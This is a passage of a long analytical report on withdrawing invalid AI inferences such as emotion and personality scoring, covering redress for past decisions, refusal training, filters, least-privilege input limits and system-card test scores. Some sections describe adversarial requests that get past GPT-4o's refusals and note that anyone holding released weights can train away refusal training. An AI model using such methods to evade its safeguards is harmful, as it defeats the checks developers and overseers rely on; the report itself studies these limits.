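| Emotion scores in Azure Face | About a year | About a year |
| IBM's Personality Insights | 13 months, for paying users | About a year |
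| Epic's first sepsis model | No end date reported | More than 100 organisations still used it three years after its replacement appeared |

The length of the transition seems to have depended on how many other systems relied on the capability, not on how much it could harm the people it judged. OpenAI could remove its stand-alone classifier overnight, whereas HireVue phased out scores that could affect whether someone got a job.

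An extra month of notice is worth giving only if it helps users more than it harms the people the software will assess in that month. The benefit shrinks as users adapt, while the harm stays roughly the same. The case for a short notice period is stronger when a tool is invalid than when it is inaccurate. A hospital that loses a mediocre but informative alert needs time to find another source of information, while an employer that loses a meaningless emotion score only has to change its software and procedures.

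Developers can also stop producing the invalid output before they shut down the service. For example, an emotion service could keep answering requests but return "no result" instead of a score, so that customers' programs would keep running while the customers rewrote them. Stopping the most consequential uses first would also help. A developer might ban a score from hiring decisions immediately but give a customer who uses it in a game another six months. Exemptions, such as Microsoft's for its accessibility products, can limit disruption too, but they need evidence that the output is sound for the exempted use.

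Some users are personally attached to the tool they lose. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, with GPT-5 in August 2025 for reasons unrelated to validity. It restored the old model to paying customers within 24 hours of their protests, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of a personal bond, such as companionship, in 27 per cent. Others complained that the sudden removal had damaged their business, or that paying customers should be able to choose their own tools.

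OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model. It gave 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. At that time, 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it every day, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after the removal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and found that users were also debating notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready. In October, a campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it without the company, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

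Users' attachment to a capability is a good reason to give them notice and help when it is withdrawn, but it isn't evidence that the capability is valid. People can judge whether they enjoy writing with GPT-4o, so OpenAI could reasonably reverse its decision to withdraw the model when they objected. Someone who likes their AI-generated personality profile may like it only because it is flattering, so protests from satisfied users would not be a reason to restore profiles that a developer had withdrawn as invalid.

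### Decisions that remain in force

In the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, most organisations that abandoned an algorithm already in use left its past decisions standing. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at résumés that software had rejected, and child-welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. Most of the algorithms' owners paid no compensation for financial losses, and none offered reparations for psychological or other non-material harm.

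People already judged received a remedy in only a few cases. In 2020, UK exam boards replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned when exams were cancelled during the pandemic. The Idaho settlement over cuts to disabled people's care budgets guaranteed that they would keep receiving the original amounts. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had severely reduced, but nothing to hundreds of others with similar cuts. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family falsely accused of benefits fraud because of an algorithm.

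Redress was easier in these cases because public bodies knew whom the algorithm had affected and still had dealings with most of them. Exam boards could also fall back on teachers' grades, and Idaho on the earlier budgets. A rejected job applicant is usually in a worse position, because the employer may no longer have the application and the job has gone to someone else.

IBM did not keep the texts that customers submitted to Personality Insights or the profiles that the service returned. This protected the privacy of the people profiled, but it also meant that IBM could not have told them about a fault in their scores. Customers may still hold the profiles they received before the service was deleted.

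### The algorithmic imprint

Reversing an algorithm's decisions can leave some of its effects in place. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses its title phrase for the effects that persist after an organisation stops using an algorithm. It finds them in data and working practices, in relations between people, and in individuals' understanding of what happened to them. The paper draws on interviews with 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, where many pupils take British A-level exams.

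The exam boards wanted to know what grade each student would have earned in an exam that never took place. They asked teachers to estimate each student's grade in each subject and to rank the students without ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, partly according to how earlier students at the same school had done. The estimates suited British schools better than Bangladeshi ones, where students often do most of their work in the last 30 to 60 days before an exam and few schools kept careful records of earlier performance. Some schools therefore set past papers, which many students completed using the published answers. Teachers also marked practice exams harshly to motivate their students, and many assumed that the algorithm would correct for this.

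Cambridge International, one of the boards, published the adjusted grades on 11 August 2020. Six days later, after protests around the world, it announced that no student would receive a grade below their teacher's estimate. The grades of all 33 students rose or stayed the same. But the teachers had produced those estimates while ranking students for the algorithm, and nobody asked them to redo them. Every teacher interviewed said they would have graded differently without the ranking.

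Ehsan and colleagues explained the idea of an imprint to participants before asking them to reflect on it, which may have encouraged answers of this kind. But the main finding does not depend on those answers, because some teachers had kept the e-mails that required a ranking without ties, and the revised grades used the same estimates. How much the ranking changed them is unknown because no one graded the students again without it.

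Emotion or personality scores could also keep affecting people after they are withdrawn. A manager may have promoted people partly on their scores, and a company may have trained its next hiring model on the people the old one selected. Removing the score from the new model would not remove its influence on the training examples. Ehsan and colleagues describe a comparable case in which Facebook stopped using its facial-recognition system but kept models trained on the data.

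Wong and Rieder (2025), in *When Algorithms Fail*, argue from the Bangladeshi case that neither switching off a system nor reversing its decisions is enough. They call for "moral repair", which also includes identifying who was responsible, admitting the harm, apologising and giving assurances that it won't happen again. When the inference was invalid, the admission also corrects a false belief. A person whom software has described as unreliable may believe it, and so may their manager, until the company tells them that the score did not measure reliability.

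### Giving back waiting time for kidneys

The most thorough example of redress comes from medicine, where doctors repaired a formula for estimating how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. The formula uses the level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles produce. From 1999, a widely used version raised the estimate for Black patients by 21 per cent, on the claim that they have more muscle on average. A later version raised it by 16 per cent. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call that claim a misconception, though they acknowledge that some experts thought removing race from the formula was unscientific.

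The adjustment mattered because US patients who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. With a 16 per cent increase, a Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to 17.2 (20 ÷ 1.16). If it was falling by 2 points a year, the patient would start about 17 months later than someone of another race with the same blood results. Under the older formula, the delay would be about 21 months.

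The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists, required hospitals to use a race-neutral formula from July 2022. This change did not correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list. A second policy, effective January 2023, gave hospitals a year to do that. Each hospital had to tell all its kidney candidates about the review, then search the records of its Black candidates for the date each would have qualified under a race-neutral formula. It submitted the corrected dates to the network, told candidates the result and formally confirmed that it had finished. All 230 active kidney programmes had done so by 4 January 2024, according to OPTN (2024), and 2,709 patients with corrected times had received a kidney from a deceased donor by that April.

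HealthDay (2026) reports on a study by Khazanchi and colleagues that followed the policy until June 2025. By then, hospitals had corrected the waiting times of 21,119 people, adding a median of 1.7 years. Transplants among Black candidates increased by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. The rate for everyone else did not change significantly, although the scarcity of kidneys might have been expected to reduce it. The study can't exclude every other cause of the increase, but a general rise in transplants would probably have shown up in both groups.

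Many patients still received no correction. CU Anschutz reports that 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings were corrected in the first year. Some of the other candidates had not lost any waiting time, but some had and could not prove it. Obayemi and colleagues examined 274 patients at a Chicago hospital whom the network had identified as possible candidates for a correction, and found that only 109 received one. The hospital could not find old enough laboratory results for 104, and by the time it reviewed the rest, 26 already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. The policy also did not help people whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant because the formula made their kidneys look healthier than they were. Boston Medical Center, where some of the researchers on the national study work, adds that hospitals have not applied the corrections consistently.

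The process worked as well as it did because the network had a list of the people affected, authority over every hospital, something valuable to give back and a better formula that hospitals could apply to old blood results. An employer that had scored applicants' emotions would have no better formula to apply, because no correction can make a picture of a scowl a reliable measure of anger. It would have to reassess applicants without the score. If it had kept the applications, it could identify the people who would have reached the next stage, tell them and invite them to apply again. Compensation may be the only remedy left for people it would have hired.

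Redress of either kind depends on old records. A developer or employer that deletes everything when it withdraws a capability may protect people's privacy, but it also destroys the evidence they would need to challenge a decision. It is better to restrict access to the records, review the decisions and then delete the data. Telling everyone at the start, as the transplant network did, also lets people look for evidence that the organisation no longer has.

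### New names and new sellers

A withdrawn capability can also return to use and be applied to new people. Los Angeles and Palo Alto both stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crime would occur, but public records showed that its maker had contracts with dozens of other US cities, many of them previously undisclosed. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. It also replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with one about data and community policing. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023, and Johnson and colleagues report that SoundThinking still maintains versions of the predictive software.

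A new name makes it harder for residents to find out that their city is buying a tool that another city has rejected. The scientific objection to predicting crime from police records still applies.

When IBM withdrew Personality Insights, other companies were already selling personality inference, so it stayed on the market without needing a new name. Customers could switch to a competitor's product and keep scoring people, and IBM had given them no scientific reason to stop.

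Vendors also have little financial reason to stop. When courts ruled against the algorithm that had cut care in Arkansas, the state paid the whole settlement and interRAI, which had developed the algorithm, paid nothing. Johnson and colleagues argue that vendors should share the liability.

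## How an inference is restricted in a general-purpose model

Microsoft could remove emotion scores from Azure Face because the service returned them as separate fields. A general-purpose model has no such fields. When a user sends ChatGPT a photograph and a question, the model uses the same weights to produce "she looks angry" as "she is wearing a red coat", and returns either as ordinary text. Users can also get a judgement of someone's character without asking for one directly, such as by asking which of two people in a picture would be easier to work with. A developer that considers an inference invalid can block it, forbid it, withhold the information it depends on, or train the model to avoid it.

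### Training, filters, rules and inputs

The most thorough approach would be to keep the relevant examples out of the training data, so that the model never learned to make the inference. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, filtering the data cannot deal with harms that depend on context, so most of the company's effective testing and safeguards come after the main training. Filtering can also remove useful information, because a model could learn what shops look like from a photograph captioned "angry customer".

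Developers therefore rely mainly on refusal training, in which they show the model unwanted requests paired with refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes this training for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Red teamers supplied requests for unsupported conclusions about people, and human reviewers checked them. One example paired a photograph and the question "What is this person's personality type?" with a one-line apology. After this training, the model refuses requests that resemble the examples, but its weights can still contain what it learned earlier about faces and the words people attach to them.

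A developer can also train a model to hedge. When asked about a speaker's accent, GPT-4o would reply, "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." The wording limits the claim to what a listener can hear, which is appropriate for an accent. But the user still gets the inference, and a customer's software may store only the word "British".

Output filters check a model's output before or as it reaches the user. For GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI built a filter that compared the model's voice with the approved one and cut off the output if they differed. In internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation. Ungrounded inferences are harder to catch. The filters for harmful content in GPT-4o's speech worked from transcripts, and a transcript of "she sounds unreliable" does not show whether the model was relying on the speaker's argument or her accent. The GPT-4o system card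 lists only training as a safeguard for inferences about speakers. A filter that worked would hide the sentence only after the model had made the inference.

Usage policies forbid customers from requesting certain inferences. They leave the model unchanged and depend on the developer's ability to notice violations and close accounts. They can, however, take context into account. A photograph of a meeting does not show whether the person asking is a manager assessing staff or a blind colleague who wants to know who is smiling, but a contract can treat the two differently.

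Developers can restrict an inference by removing the evidence for it from the model's input. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a report that GPT-4V at one time received pictures with the faces blurred. Blurring prevents the model from drawing conclusions from a scowl, but the model can still guess from clothes, posture and surroundings. Blurring also removes information that users may legitimately want. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, tested GPT-4V from March 2023, and its testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces of people they met. OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let the product describe faces without naming anyone.

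The bluntest way to restrict an inference is to withhold a whole type of input. OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 but gave only selected testers access to image input in 2023, before releasing it broadly that September. Until then, the restriction kept the public from using the model to judge a stranger's personality from a photograph, but it also blocked ordinary uses such as reading a menu, even though the model could do both.

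### GPT-4o's two categories

The GPT-4o card is the most useful record of how a developer decided which inferences to restrict, because it defines two categories and sets a different response for each. An ungrounded inference is one about a speaker that "could not be determined solely from audio content". The examples are race, occupation or socioeconomic status, religious beliefs, personality traits, political attributes, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. Sensitive trait attribution is an inference that "could plausibly be determined solely from audio content", such as accent or nationality.

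OpenAI trained the model to refuse ungrounded inferences and hedge its answers about sensitive traits. The share of test requests that it handled correctly rose from 0.60 in an early version to 0.84 in the released one. The company published only this combined score, so the remaining 0.16 doesn't distinguish invalid inferences, such as judging someone's intelligence from their voice, from errors that give the user no invalid inference. The model may, for example, have refused a harmless question about an accent or answered it without a hedge.

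Let *u* be the share of test requests that asked for ungrounded inferences, *r* the share of those that the model refused, and *h* the share of the other requests that it answered with a proper hedge. Then

0.84 = *ur* + (1 − *u*)*h*

OpenAI did not publish any of the three values on the right. The table shows the worst result for each category under different assumptions about the test.

| Requests that were ungrounded (assumed) | Ungrounded requests answered, if all the errors were there | Sensitive-trait requests mishandled, if all the errors were there |
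|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64% | 21% |
| 50% | 32% | 32% |
| 75% | 21% | 64% |

The model may have refused every ungrounded request, or it may have answered a third or more of them. If 84 per cent of the test requests were ungrounded, a model that refused every question about a speaker would also have scored 0.84.

OpenAI avoided this problem in the same card by reporting two separate rates when it tested whether GPT-4o would identify people by their voices. The released model refused in 98 per cent of the cases where it should refuse. It answered in 83 per cent of the cases where it should answer, such as when someone recites "four score and seven years ago" and the user asks whom they are quoting. With equal numbers of each, a pooled score would have been about 90 per cent, and readers could not have seen that nearly nine in ten of the errors were needless refusals.

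We also can't infer from the 0.16 how often real users received an ungrounded inference, because that depends on what they asked. The score may not measure whether the model was right about the speaker, either. OpenAI called it "safe behavior accuracy", so a carefully hedged answer that named the wrong accent may have counted as correct.

### Where emotion belongs

Neither definition mentions emotion. Both give examples instead of complete lists, so the omission does not settle how GPT-4o was supposed to respond. OpenAI had considered the subject. Its red teamers tested "emotional perception", and the GPT-4V card had raised, but not answered, the question of whether models should be allowed to infer emotions from pictures of people.

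Applying the definitions requires a judgement about how much a voice reveals. In the home recordings by Sears and colleagues, children raised their voices in fewer than half of angry situations, so a listener who relied on loudness would miss most of the anger. Anger looks ungrounded if the test is whether audio alone can determine it, but a developer who asks whether audio could plausibly determine it might call it a sensitive trait and let the model hedge. The classification also depends on what the user asks. Other listeners can check an answer to "Does she sound tense?" against the recording, whereas "Is she angry?" is about something outside it.

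Nationality raises the same difficulty, although OpenAI did classify it. A British accent is audible, but the speaker may have grown up in Britain and hold another country's passport. The hedge in OpenAI's example is sound because it describes only the accent.

Emotion is also harder to give up than the other inferences. A voice assistant that ignored tone would miss sarcasm and might respond badly to a user in distress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the announcement of its current voice models, lists self-harm, psychosis and mania among the areas the company tested. Some signs of these will be in the user's words, but a developer that wants a model to respond to how people sound has a reason to keep the underlying ability and restrict only some of its uses.

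### What "ungrounded" explains

A study by He and colleagues found that users could still obtain inferences that OpenAI had restricted in GPT-4o, sometimes with non-trivial accuracy. This is strong evidence that the model kept these abilities after refusal training, but weaker evidence that the inferences OpenAI called ungrounded had a basis. The study tested identity, gender and emotion, but not intelligence, personality or criminal history. OpenAI treats identifying a speaker as a privacy problem, and its list of ungrounded inferences includes gender identity, which is different from whether a voice sounds male or female. The emotion recordings came from actors performing happiness and anger, so a correct answer identified the emotion performed, which the actor may not have felt.

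Still, the finding shows that "ungrounded" is a poor general explanation for a refusal. The inferences on OpenAI's list fail for different reasons. Eye colour is a definite fact, but a voice doesn't reveal it. Intelligence is a construct, and people would first have to agree how to measure it. Race may be partly audible, since He and colleagues cite research in which vocal features carried information about it. A partial cue is not enough to determine anything about one speaker, just as a scowl makes anger more likely but usually means something else. But if a model can guess a speaker's race better than chance, the main reason to refuse is what people might do with the guess.

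A developer could give a separate reason for refusing to infer each trait. The model would refuse to assess intelligence because a voice is not good evidence of it, and refuse to guess race because the guess invites discrimination. New evidence could overturn the first refusal without affecting the second. If the developer calls both inferences ungrounded, every study that finds some accuracy will seem to discredit the whole policy.

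Refusals also cover only what a user asks the model to state. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o recordings of 43 synthetic voices, each saying the same sentence about being a great construction worker, and asked whether the speaker should be promoted. They did not ask about gender, so the model had no request to refuse. It recommended promotion for 65 per cent of the male voices and 35 per cent of the female ones. When the sentence was about being a great make-up salesperson, it recommended promotion for 45 per cent of the male voices and 26 per cent of the female ones.

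The samples were small. The first result was 13 of 20 male voices and 8 of 23 female voices, a gap that chance could produce fairly easily, and some variations of the test showed less bias or none. The result is better evidence of inconsistency than of a general preference for men. An employer who asked for a promotion decision would have received different answers to identical words, and no test of refusals would have detected the inconsistency.

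### Giving the model less to hear

He et al. propose applying the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. A program for reading documents does not need the microphone, and a bank teller does not need to see a customer's credit history. Similarly, a voice assistant that carries out spoken commands needs the words but not the sound of the voice, so a separate program can transcribe the speech and pass on only the text. The model would then have received the same sentence for all 43 voices in the promotion test.

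In another test by the same researchers, the model received only transcripts of speech in a simulated workplace where the instructions prohibited emotion recognition. It refused every request to name the speaker's emotion. The transcripts contained neutral sentences, so the model had little from which to infer emotion anyway. Least privilege is meant to work this way, by limiting the data a model receives so that the restriction does not depend on the model recognising a forbidden request.

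Some tasks depend on how a person speaks as well as on the words. A pronunciation tutor needs audio of how a student forms each sound, but it doesn't need the student's identity. He et al. suggest disguising speakers' voices in the training data, or removing particular features from a recording before the model receives it. Researchers have developed ways to anonymise voices, but it is not yet clear how well they would work in audio language models. For example, removing pitch to hide a speaker's sex might also remove the intonation that the tutor is supposed to correct.

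Critics could object that training a model to refuse is simpler, and that models that process images raise the same risks. He and colleagues reply that speech is easier to separate into parts than a picture, because a transcript preserves most of what a speaker means. A written description of a photograph loses much more. Their argument is persuasive for dictation and simple commands but weaker for conversation.

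A model given only a transcript can still make some doubtful inferences. HireVue now scores only applicants' words, and IBM's Personality Insights worked entirely from text. Applying least privilege by withholding audio can stop a model from judging diligence by accent, but the model can still judge it from a few sentences, and there is no better evidence that this judgement is valid.

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. The original ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence to transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Live, the company criticised this design because information could get lost between the models and the replies were slow and stilted. Its next system, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound within a single model. GPT-Live goes further and listens continuously, even while it is speaking. OpenAI kept the older versions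 available when GPT-Live launched, so ChatGPT users could still choose the three-model system. The information that OpenAI regards as lost in transcription includes the tone and accent that He and colleagues would often prefer to withhold.

### Policies and test results in 2026

The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, unless this is necessary for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits predicting crime solely from someone's traits or profile, and evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including "inferring sensitive attributes". Decisions that materially affect people's interests in areas such as employment require human review.

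OpenAI lists its bans on inference under privacy, in wording that comes largely from European law. The company revised its policies on 29 January 2025 to clarify what applicable laws prohibit, four days before the EU's ban on emotion recognition took effect. A help page, OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, lists the same practice among those the Act bans. The policy goes further than the Act because it applies to OpenAI's customers everywhere and does not limit the ban to faces, voices and other biometric data. An employer who asks a model whether an employee's e-mail sounds resentful may be breaking OpenAI's rules, although the Act's ban does not cover inferences from written text under the European Commission's guidelines.

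Outside work and education, the policy is less clear about inferring emotions. A shop that used a model to score customers' happiness from video would be classifying people by biometric data, which the policy seems to forbid. The policy probably isn't aimed at someone who asks how a friend in a holiday photograph is feeling, although the photograph is no better evidence of feelings than the shop's video.

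Anthropic's restrictions also concentrate on surveillance and sensitive traits. *Updating our Usage Policy* announced bans on analysing biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religious beliefs, and on building systems that infer emotions for purposes such as interrogation. The company presented both bans as privacy protections. *Usage Policy Update* later reworded the rules for law enforcement without changing what they allow, and kept the restrictions on profiling and biometric monitoring. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) applies the rules to agents, which can search for information and act on it, and prohibits customers from having them compile profiles of people based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances.

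Banning an inference for purposes such as interrogation is narrower than banning it entirely. Microsoft retired emotion scores in Azure Face partly because the link between expressions and feelings did not generalise, a problem that applies in a shop as much as in an interrogation room. The current rules at OpenAI and Anthropic instead restrict an inference based on the harm it could do in a particular setting. These rules would still make sense if emotion recognition became reliable, but they leave customers free to use an invalid inference wherever the developer sees little danger.

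Published test results have become less informative about these inferences. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, gave a separate score for ungrounded inference from images and distinguished ordinary requests from adversarial ones, which try to get around the model's refusal. More recent cards contain no comparable score.

| Model | Input | What OpenAI tested | Correct responses |
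|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (September 2023) | Images | Refusing ungrounded inferences | 100% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Voice | Refusing ungrounded inferences and hedging on sensitive traits, pooled | 84% |
| o3 (April 2025) | Images | Refusing ungrounded inferences | 99% ordinary, 92% adversarial |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | Images | Refusing ungrounded inferences | 95% ordinary, 81% adversarial |
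| GPT-Live (July 2026) | Voice | Red-teaming on identifying speakers and sensitive traits | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Images | Disallowed requests combining text and images | No separate score for ungrounded inferences |

The rows don't form a trend because the tests differed. GPT-4V's perfect score came from OpenAI's internal tests, after the company had trained the model on similar requests from its red teamers. OpenAI gave o3 and o4-mini adversarial requests as well, and o4-mini failed to refuse about one in five of them. Both image tests measured only whether the models refused, so a model that declined to say anything about people would have passed. This matters to the blind users who want faces described.

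OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that red teamers examined speaker identification and sensitive traits along with other risks, and that their early findings led the company to focus instead on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Safeguards now check what users and the model say during a conversation, and can interrupt a reply or end the call. The published scores cover eight kinds of content, including self-harm, hate and personal data, but not inferences about a speaker's character. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports on images that accompany disallowed requests in general.

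OpenAI may have dropped the older test because its best models almost always passed. It has retired other tests for that reason, including some for malicious instructions hidden in documents. It may also have relaxed the refusals deliberately. In 2023 it called them a conservative approach and hoped that models would eventually answer questions about people in low-risk contexts. It now reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models. Without the missing score, a customer cannot tell from the card's image tests whether Astra will guess a stranger's personality or refuse.

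Outside researchers could test the models themselves, as He and colleagues did with GPT-4o under OpenAI's protection for good-faith safety testing. OpenAI's current usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", which may discourage researchers who have not asked for permission. He and colleagues also note that commercial developers often keep their safety tests private, so others cannot run them on a competitor's model or a later version.

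### When the behaviour changes

Microsoft told its customers which seven attributes Azure Face would stop returning, and when. A developer who builds on a general-purpose model may get no equivalent notice, because a change in what the model refuses does not retire any feature. For example, if a new version of the model begins to treat "is she smiling?" as a request for an ungrounded inference, an application that uses it to describe photographs to blind users will keep running but will start refusing to answer that question.

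OpenAI gives developers several kinds of general information. It announced the latest changes to its usage policies on 21 October 2026, 30 days before they took effect, and customers can sign up for such updates. It also publishes system cards with new models and sometimes corrects the cards. But a card describes a model at one point in time. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that the figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A developer who relied on the original card may therefore have outdated numbers. GPT-Live passes difficult questions to a separate model, which OpenAI plans to keep replacing with newer ones.

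OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI promises users of its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, transparency about the important rules and the reasons for them. Businesses that build on its models can read the same document, but they cannot learn from a rule how often a particular version follows it.

Developers can protect themselves by running a fixed set of requests on every new version before they switch to it. The set should include inferences the model ought to refuse, descriptions it ought to give, and decisions such as the promotion test, where a trait might influence the answer without appearing in it. Scoring these separately would show whether one had improved while another got worse, which GPT-4o's pooled score concealed.

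All of these restrictions are easier to maintain while the company that made the model also runs it. Once the company releases the model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The company can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete existing copies or make anyone install the correction. It also cannot filter what those copies produce or close the accounts of people who misuse them. The copies retain any refusal training, but anyone with the weights can remove its effect by training the model further. A licence can prohibit emotion inference, although the company will seldom see what people do with their copies.

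The company would therefore have to remove the ability before release, and nobody has a dependable way to do that. He and colleagues cite research in which safety training and "unlearning", which tries to make a trained model forget something, often failed to remove the underlying information. They also found that many open-source audio projects do not test for these risks. Public benchmarks even reward audio models for recognising a speaker's age, gender and emotion.

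In October, a campaigner asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights to save a model that people had grown attached to. If OpenAI had agreed, anyone with a copy could have decided whether the model should keep refusing to judge a speaker's intelligence.

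## Which abilities of general-purpose models face the same doubt

A general-purpose model can prove a theorem, fix a program, summarise a report, guess a stranger's character and explain its own answers. A developer can't validate every ability separately but can sort them by how someone would settle a dispute about the output.

People can check some model outputs. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a program verifies each step, and a mathematician only has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. Engineers run a model's code against tests, and if the tests are faulty, another engineer can correct them using the specification. People can check a summary against the document and a forecast by waiting for the outcome. In all these cases, people may find that an output is wrong, but they rarely argue about whether it measures anything.

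Other outputs describe a quality that nobody can look up, such as whether an applicant is conscientious. A small change in a request can be enough to produce such an output. A manager can check a model's summary of a customer's complaint against the letter, but could not confirm the model's answer to "Is she a difficult person?" from any letter. Similarly, people testing AI-text detectors can know who worded an essay but not who did the thinking.

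Three abilities that depend on hidden qualities already have users, which makes them the main candidates for withdrawal.

| Ability | Construct | Proxy | Available ground truth | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging personality or employability | Lasting traits, or aptitude for a job | A person's words, voice or face | Questionnaires, acquaintances' ratings and later job performance, all imperfect | Employers and the vendors of interview software |
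| Simulating survey respondents | What a group of people think or would buy | Answers that a model gives in the role of invented people | A survey of real people, which the user hoped to avoid | Market researchers and some social scientists |
| Explaining an answer | The process that produced the answer | The reasoning the model writes down | Experiments that change the reasoning or the question | Developers who monitor models, and users who read the reasoning |

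### Personality and employability

Earlier research on video interviews found that words reveal more about personality than faces or voices do, so text is the most favourable test for a model. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. In the same session, 518 of them completed a ten-item personality questionnaire. Three models, from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, read the transcripts and scored each person on the Big Five traits. The best correlation with the questionnaire was 0.25, for conscientiousness, so the scores shared about 6 per cent of their variance with participants' self-descriptions. No model's correlation exceeded 0.15 on any other trait.

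After a correction for chance, agreement between the models' scores and the questionnaire scores was close to zero. The models usually came within one point on a five-point scale, but, as with IBM's Personality Insights, a program that knew nothing about the people could also keep its errors small. The scores were very stable, and when Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times, its conscientiousness scores had a consistency coefficient of 1.00. A recruiter who repeats a request and gets the same score may mistake that consistency for accuracy.

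The questionnaire had only two items for each trait, which lowers the correlations. If its reliability was 0.6, even perfect judgments of personality would correlate with its scores at only √0.6 ≈ 0.77. Correcting for this would raise the best result from 0.25 to 0.32, which is still weak.

The strongest study on the other side is *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). In it, commercial language models scored people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least about as well as other people's judgements usually do. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the scores also predicted people's emotions, stress, social behaviour and whether they had received a mental-health diagnosis. These predictions are better evidence than agreement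 with a questionnaire, because a personality trait ought to affect such things. But some of these outcomes were probably self-reported too, and people who describe themselves gloomily may do so everywhere.

In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, models rated psychiatric symptoms from a few minutes of audio diaries, and their ratings correlated 0.42 on average with self-reports. Ratings by friends, relatives and clinicians typically correlate at 0.43 to 0.45. The models' ratings also matched self-reports of the same kind of symptom better than self-reports of other kinds, so they reflected more than a general impression of distress.

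The different material may explain much of the disagreement. A diary covers several ordinary days, whereas the interviews covered selected events, and their participants came from studies of how people adjust to stressful changes. A newer model did not help with interviews. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* tested GPT-5 mini on 518 interviews, apparently the same ones, and found a best correlation of 0.158. Customising a model may help more. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, agreement with self-reports rose with customisation and was lowest when a model had no training for the task, as would be the case for a manager using a chatbot.

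Employability has a somewhat better ground truth, because employers can see how the people they hire perform. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* found that a chatbot made applicants less likely to give flattering answers but predicted outcomes less well than conventional tests did. The good results from diaries may not carry over to hiring, because people writing diaries are not trying to win a job. The evidence therefore justifies more research on diaries, but not letting a general-purpose model judge an applicant's character from an interview.

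### Simulated survey respondents

A company that wants to know how a new toothpaste will sell can survey several hundred people, or it can have a model answer the survey as several hundred invented people of different ages and incomes. Researchers call these invented respondents a silicon sample.

The best commercial result comes from a method that the consultancy PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, described in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). The model writes each invented person's opinion as free text, and software turns the text into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. In 2025, Maier and colleagues tested the method against 57 surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 human responses. The simulated ranking of the products matched the human ranking about 90 per cent as well as a repeat of the human survey would have.

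Simulations of national opinion have done worse. *Answering the persona, not the person* also reports a 2026 test on the European Social Survey, in which the simulated averages for each country had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Telling the model which country the respondents came from raised the correlation to 0.52, which still leaves 73 per cent of the variation between countries unexplained. Results were also much worse for some survey questions than for others.

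A simulated sample can also have accurate averages but misrepresent the people behind them. Suppose that half the public would pay more for recyclable packaging and that half distrust large companies. The table shows a real and a simulated sample that both match these totals.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay more, and distrust large companies | 40% | 25% |
| Would pay more, but trust large companies | 10% | 25% |
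| Would not pay more, but distrust large companies | 10% | 25% |
| Would not pay more, and trust large companies | 40% | 25% |

The two attitudes correlate at 0.6 among the real people and at zero among the simulated ones. A large company would learn from the real survey, but not from the simulation, that the most likely customers for its new packaging distrust the company.

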